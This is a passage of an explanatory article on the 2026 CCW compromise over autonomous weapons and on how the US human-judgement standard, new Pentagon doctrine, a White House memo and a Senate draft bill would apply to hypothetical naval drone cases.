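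The conference reached a compromise early on 21 November. Anews reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend its legal form in 2028. That form could be a binding protocol to the CCW. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties agreed on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

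A large majority of states wanted to go further and negotiate an instrument, but they could not overcome the consensus rule. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the existing treaty's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. By the end of the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number of states supporting a treaty at more than 95.

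### Why states disagree about a treaty

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that international law already applies fully to these weapons, and saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. The delegate called human control an important means of obeying the law, according to the United Nations transcript, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Israel's delegate likewise considered existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions.

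The United States praised the September report for its characterisation of autonomous weapons and its account of control and judgement. The US delegate wanted experts to spend several more years studying how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons, and wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about national practice. These topics are useful, particularly for naval software that engineers update between patrols, but voluntary exchanges would not restrict a state that chose to attack without a communications link to an operator.

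In a brief statement, China's delegate welcomed the report, supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies within the convention, and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. The statement did not commit China to supporting or opposing a binding treaty. India's delegate wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology, noting that states face different security conditions.

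In response to arguments for more discussion, Austria's delegate said that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. Austria also feared that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. This is a practical concern at sea, where two navies in the same strait might disagree about what a drone may do when jammed. Panama's delegate argued during the expert group's final session that states need human control to determine who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law.

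The ICRC wants a binding treaty because it doubts that autonomous weapons can follow the rules when a situation changes. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told WGCU that the technology cannot recognize, as a human can, the contextual signs that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. In a working paper published before the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) judged the draft strong enough to start negotiations, but recommended adding its long-standing proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit others to attacking objects that are military by nature. After the conference, the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

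Campaigners had asked for a one-year negotiating mandate. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) before the conference, they argued that open-ended talks would stall while armed forces kept developing and deploying the weapons. Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only under meaningful human control. After the conference, it criticised the mandate as watered down and objected that states had excluded civil society from many of the discussions.

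States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. South Africa wants negotiations on binding rules, but it warned in September against moving them elsewhere because the CCW includes states with very different military interests. A treaty made without the United States and Russia could be much stricter, but it would not bind two of the navies most likely to use these weapons. It might still influence them. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but according to WGCU it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile.

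### The American standard of human judgement

US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz explains that the directive's drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop". They required a person to make an informed decision before force is used and to remain accountable for it, but not to approve each target.

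Horowitz illustrates the difference with a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorises the use of force, and a pilot launches the missile in an area without communications. The missile then uses AI software to search for a target, and nobody can overrule it. In Horowitz's view, the commander and the pilot have both exercised judgement. A harder example is an uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers wherever it finds them on its mission. Horowitz thinks the commander's decision to send the aircraft would provide the necessary judgement, as long as testing had shown that the aircraft could accurately identify those bombers.

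The vehicle in case C resembles this aircraft, but its targets are warships instead of bombers. Horowitz considers it easier to show that software can recognise ships or aircraft than that it can judge people, and expects autonomous weapons to work better in less cluttered surroundings. By this reasoning, a commander who sent a well-tested vehicle into quiet waters could meet the American standard, although the vehicle would still need senior approval. But the vehicle's mission lasts ten days, much longer than an aircraft's, so the facts behind the commander's decision have more time to change. The directive sets no numerical limit on how old a judgement can be and still count as appropriate.

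The standard is intentionally vague. Tan cites a 2016 American statement to the UN that said the right level of judgement varies with the setting and depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon could fail. This flexibility makes sense because missile defence and a long search for a warship need different rules. But it also makes the standard difficult to enforce, since two officers could disagree about case C and both cite the standard.

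The directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon, but Tan thinks it is most naturally read to mean that the American military does not currently authorise the use of fully autonomous weapons for attack. The department has never said this directly. Tan also points to reported work on Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually attack with full autonomy.

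### New doctrine and an overdue revision

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, found a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter says that the speed of war and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use.

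The chapter describes what forces may need later, so the directive still governs whether a navy may send out the vehicle in case C. But the doctrine shows that American planners see full autonomy as a likely answer to fast attacks as well as a remedy for lost communications.

In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September and no revised version appears to have been published, so the January 2023 text remains in force.

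The White House memorandum gives some indication of what the revision should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be designed to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator can do this in case A, but not in case B once the link is lost, or in case C at any time after launch. If the Pentagon applied this definition strictly to weapons, the new directive could restrict silent patrols more than the old one. The Pentagon could also decide that a design which permits correction under normal conditions is enough.

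In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June, Senator Gallego's office (2026) raised the opposite concern, that a rushed revision would weaken testing and human judgement. Gallego warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, and that this prospect might encourage an enemy to cause one deliberately. A drone boat in a busy strait would be an obvious target, because an enemy could imitate a threat to make the boat fire at a civilian vessel.

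### Naval promises and a draft law

Senior officers sometimes promise more human control than the directive requires. Admiral Brad Cooper said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, which would have ruled out the attack in case C and an unsupervised attack in case B. A Pentagon official similarly told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Neither statement changed the directive, which allows weapons that do. Horowitz recalls an Air Force official who endorsed "meaningful human control" although the government has consistently opposed the phrase, and he attributes such inconsistencies to the size of the organisation.

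The Navy's own practice is closer to the directive than to Cooper's promise that humans always decide. A sailor who switches the Phalanx gun to automatic judges the situation as a whole, and the gun then selects each target. That is defensible for a last defence against missiles, but it keeps Cooper's promise only if switching the gun to automatic counts as deciding to fire on each target.

Congress may turn some of these promises into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would define the American standard more precisely. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. The same draft urges the Pentagon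 to "maximize uses" of the technology.

A drone with a working link, as in case A, could meet these requirements. The vehicle in case C would have great difficulty meeting them, since nobody could supervise it, stop it or see its data during the patrol. It could, however, keep a record for investigators to read if it returned. The draft also calls for "fail-safe" mechanisms, meaning a way for people to take manual control. In case B, jamming would block manual control too, so a navy would still need a device that makes the drone hold fire without any human action.
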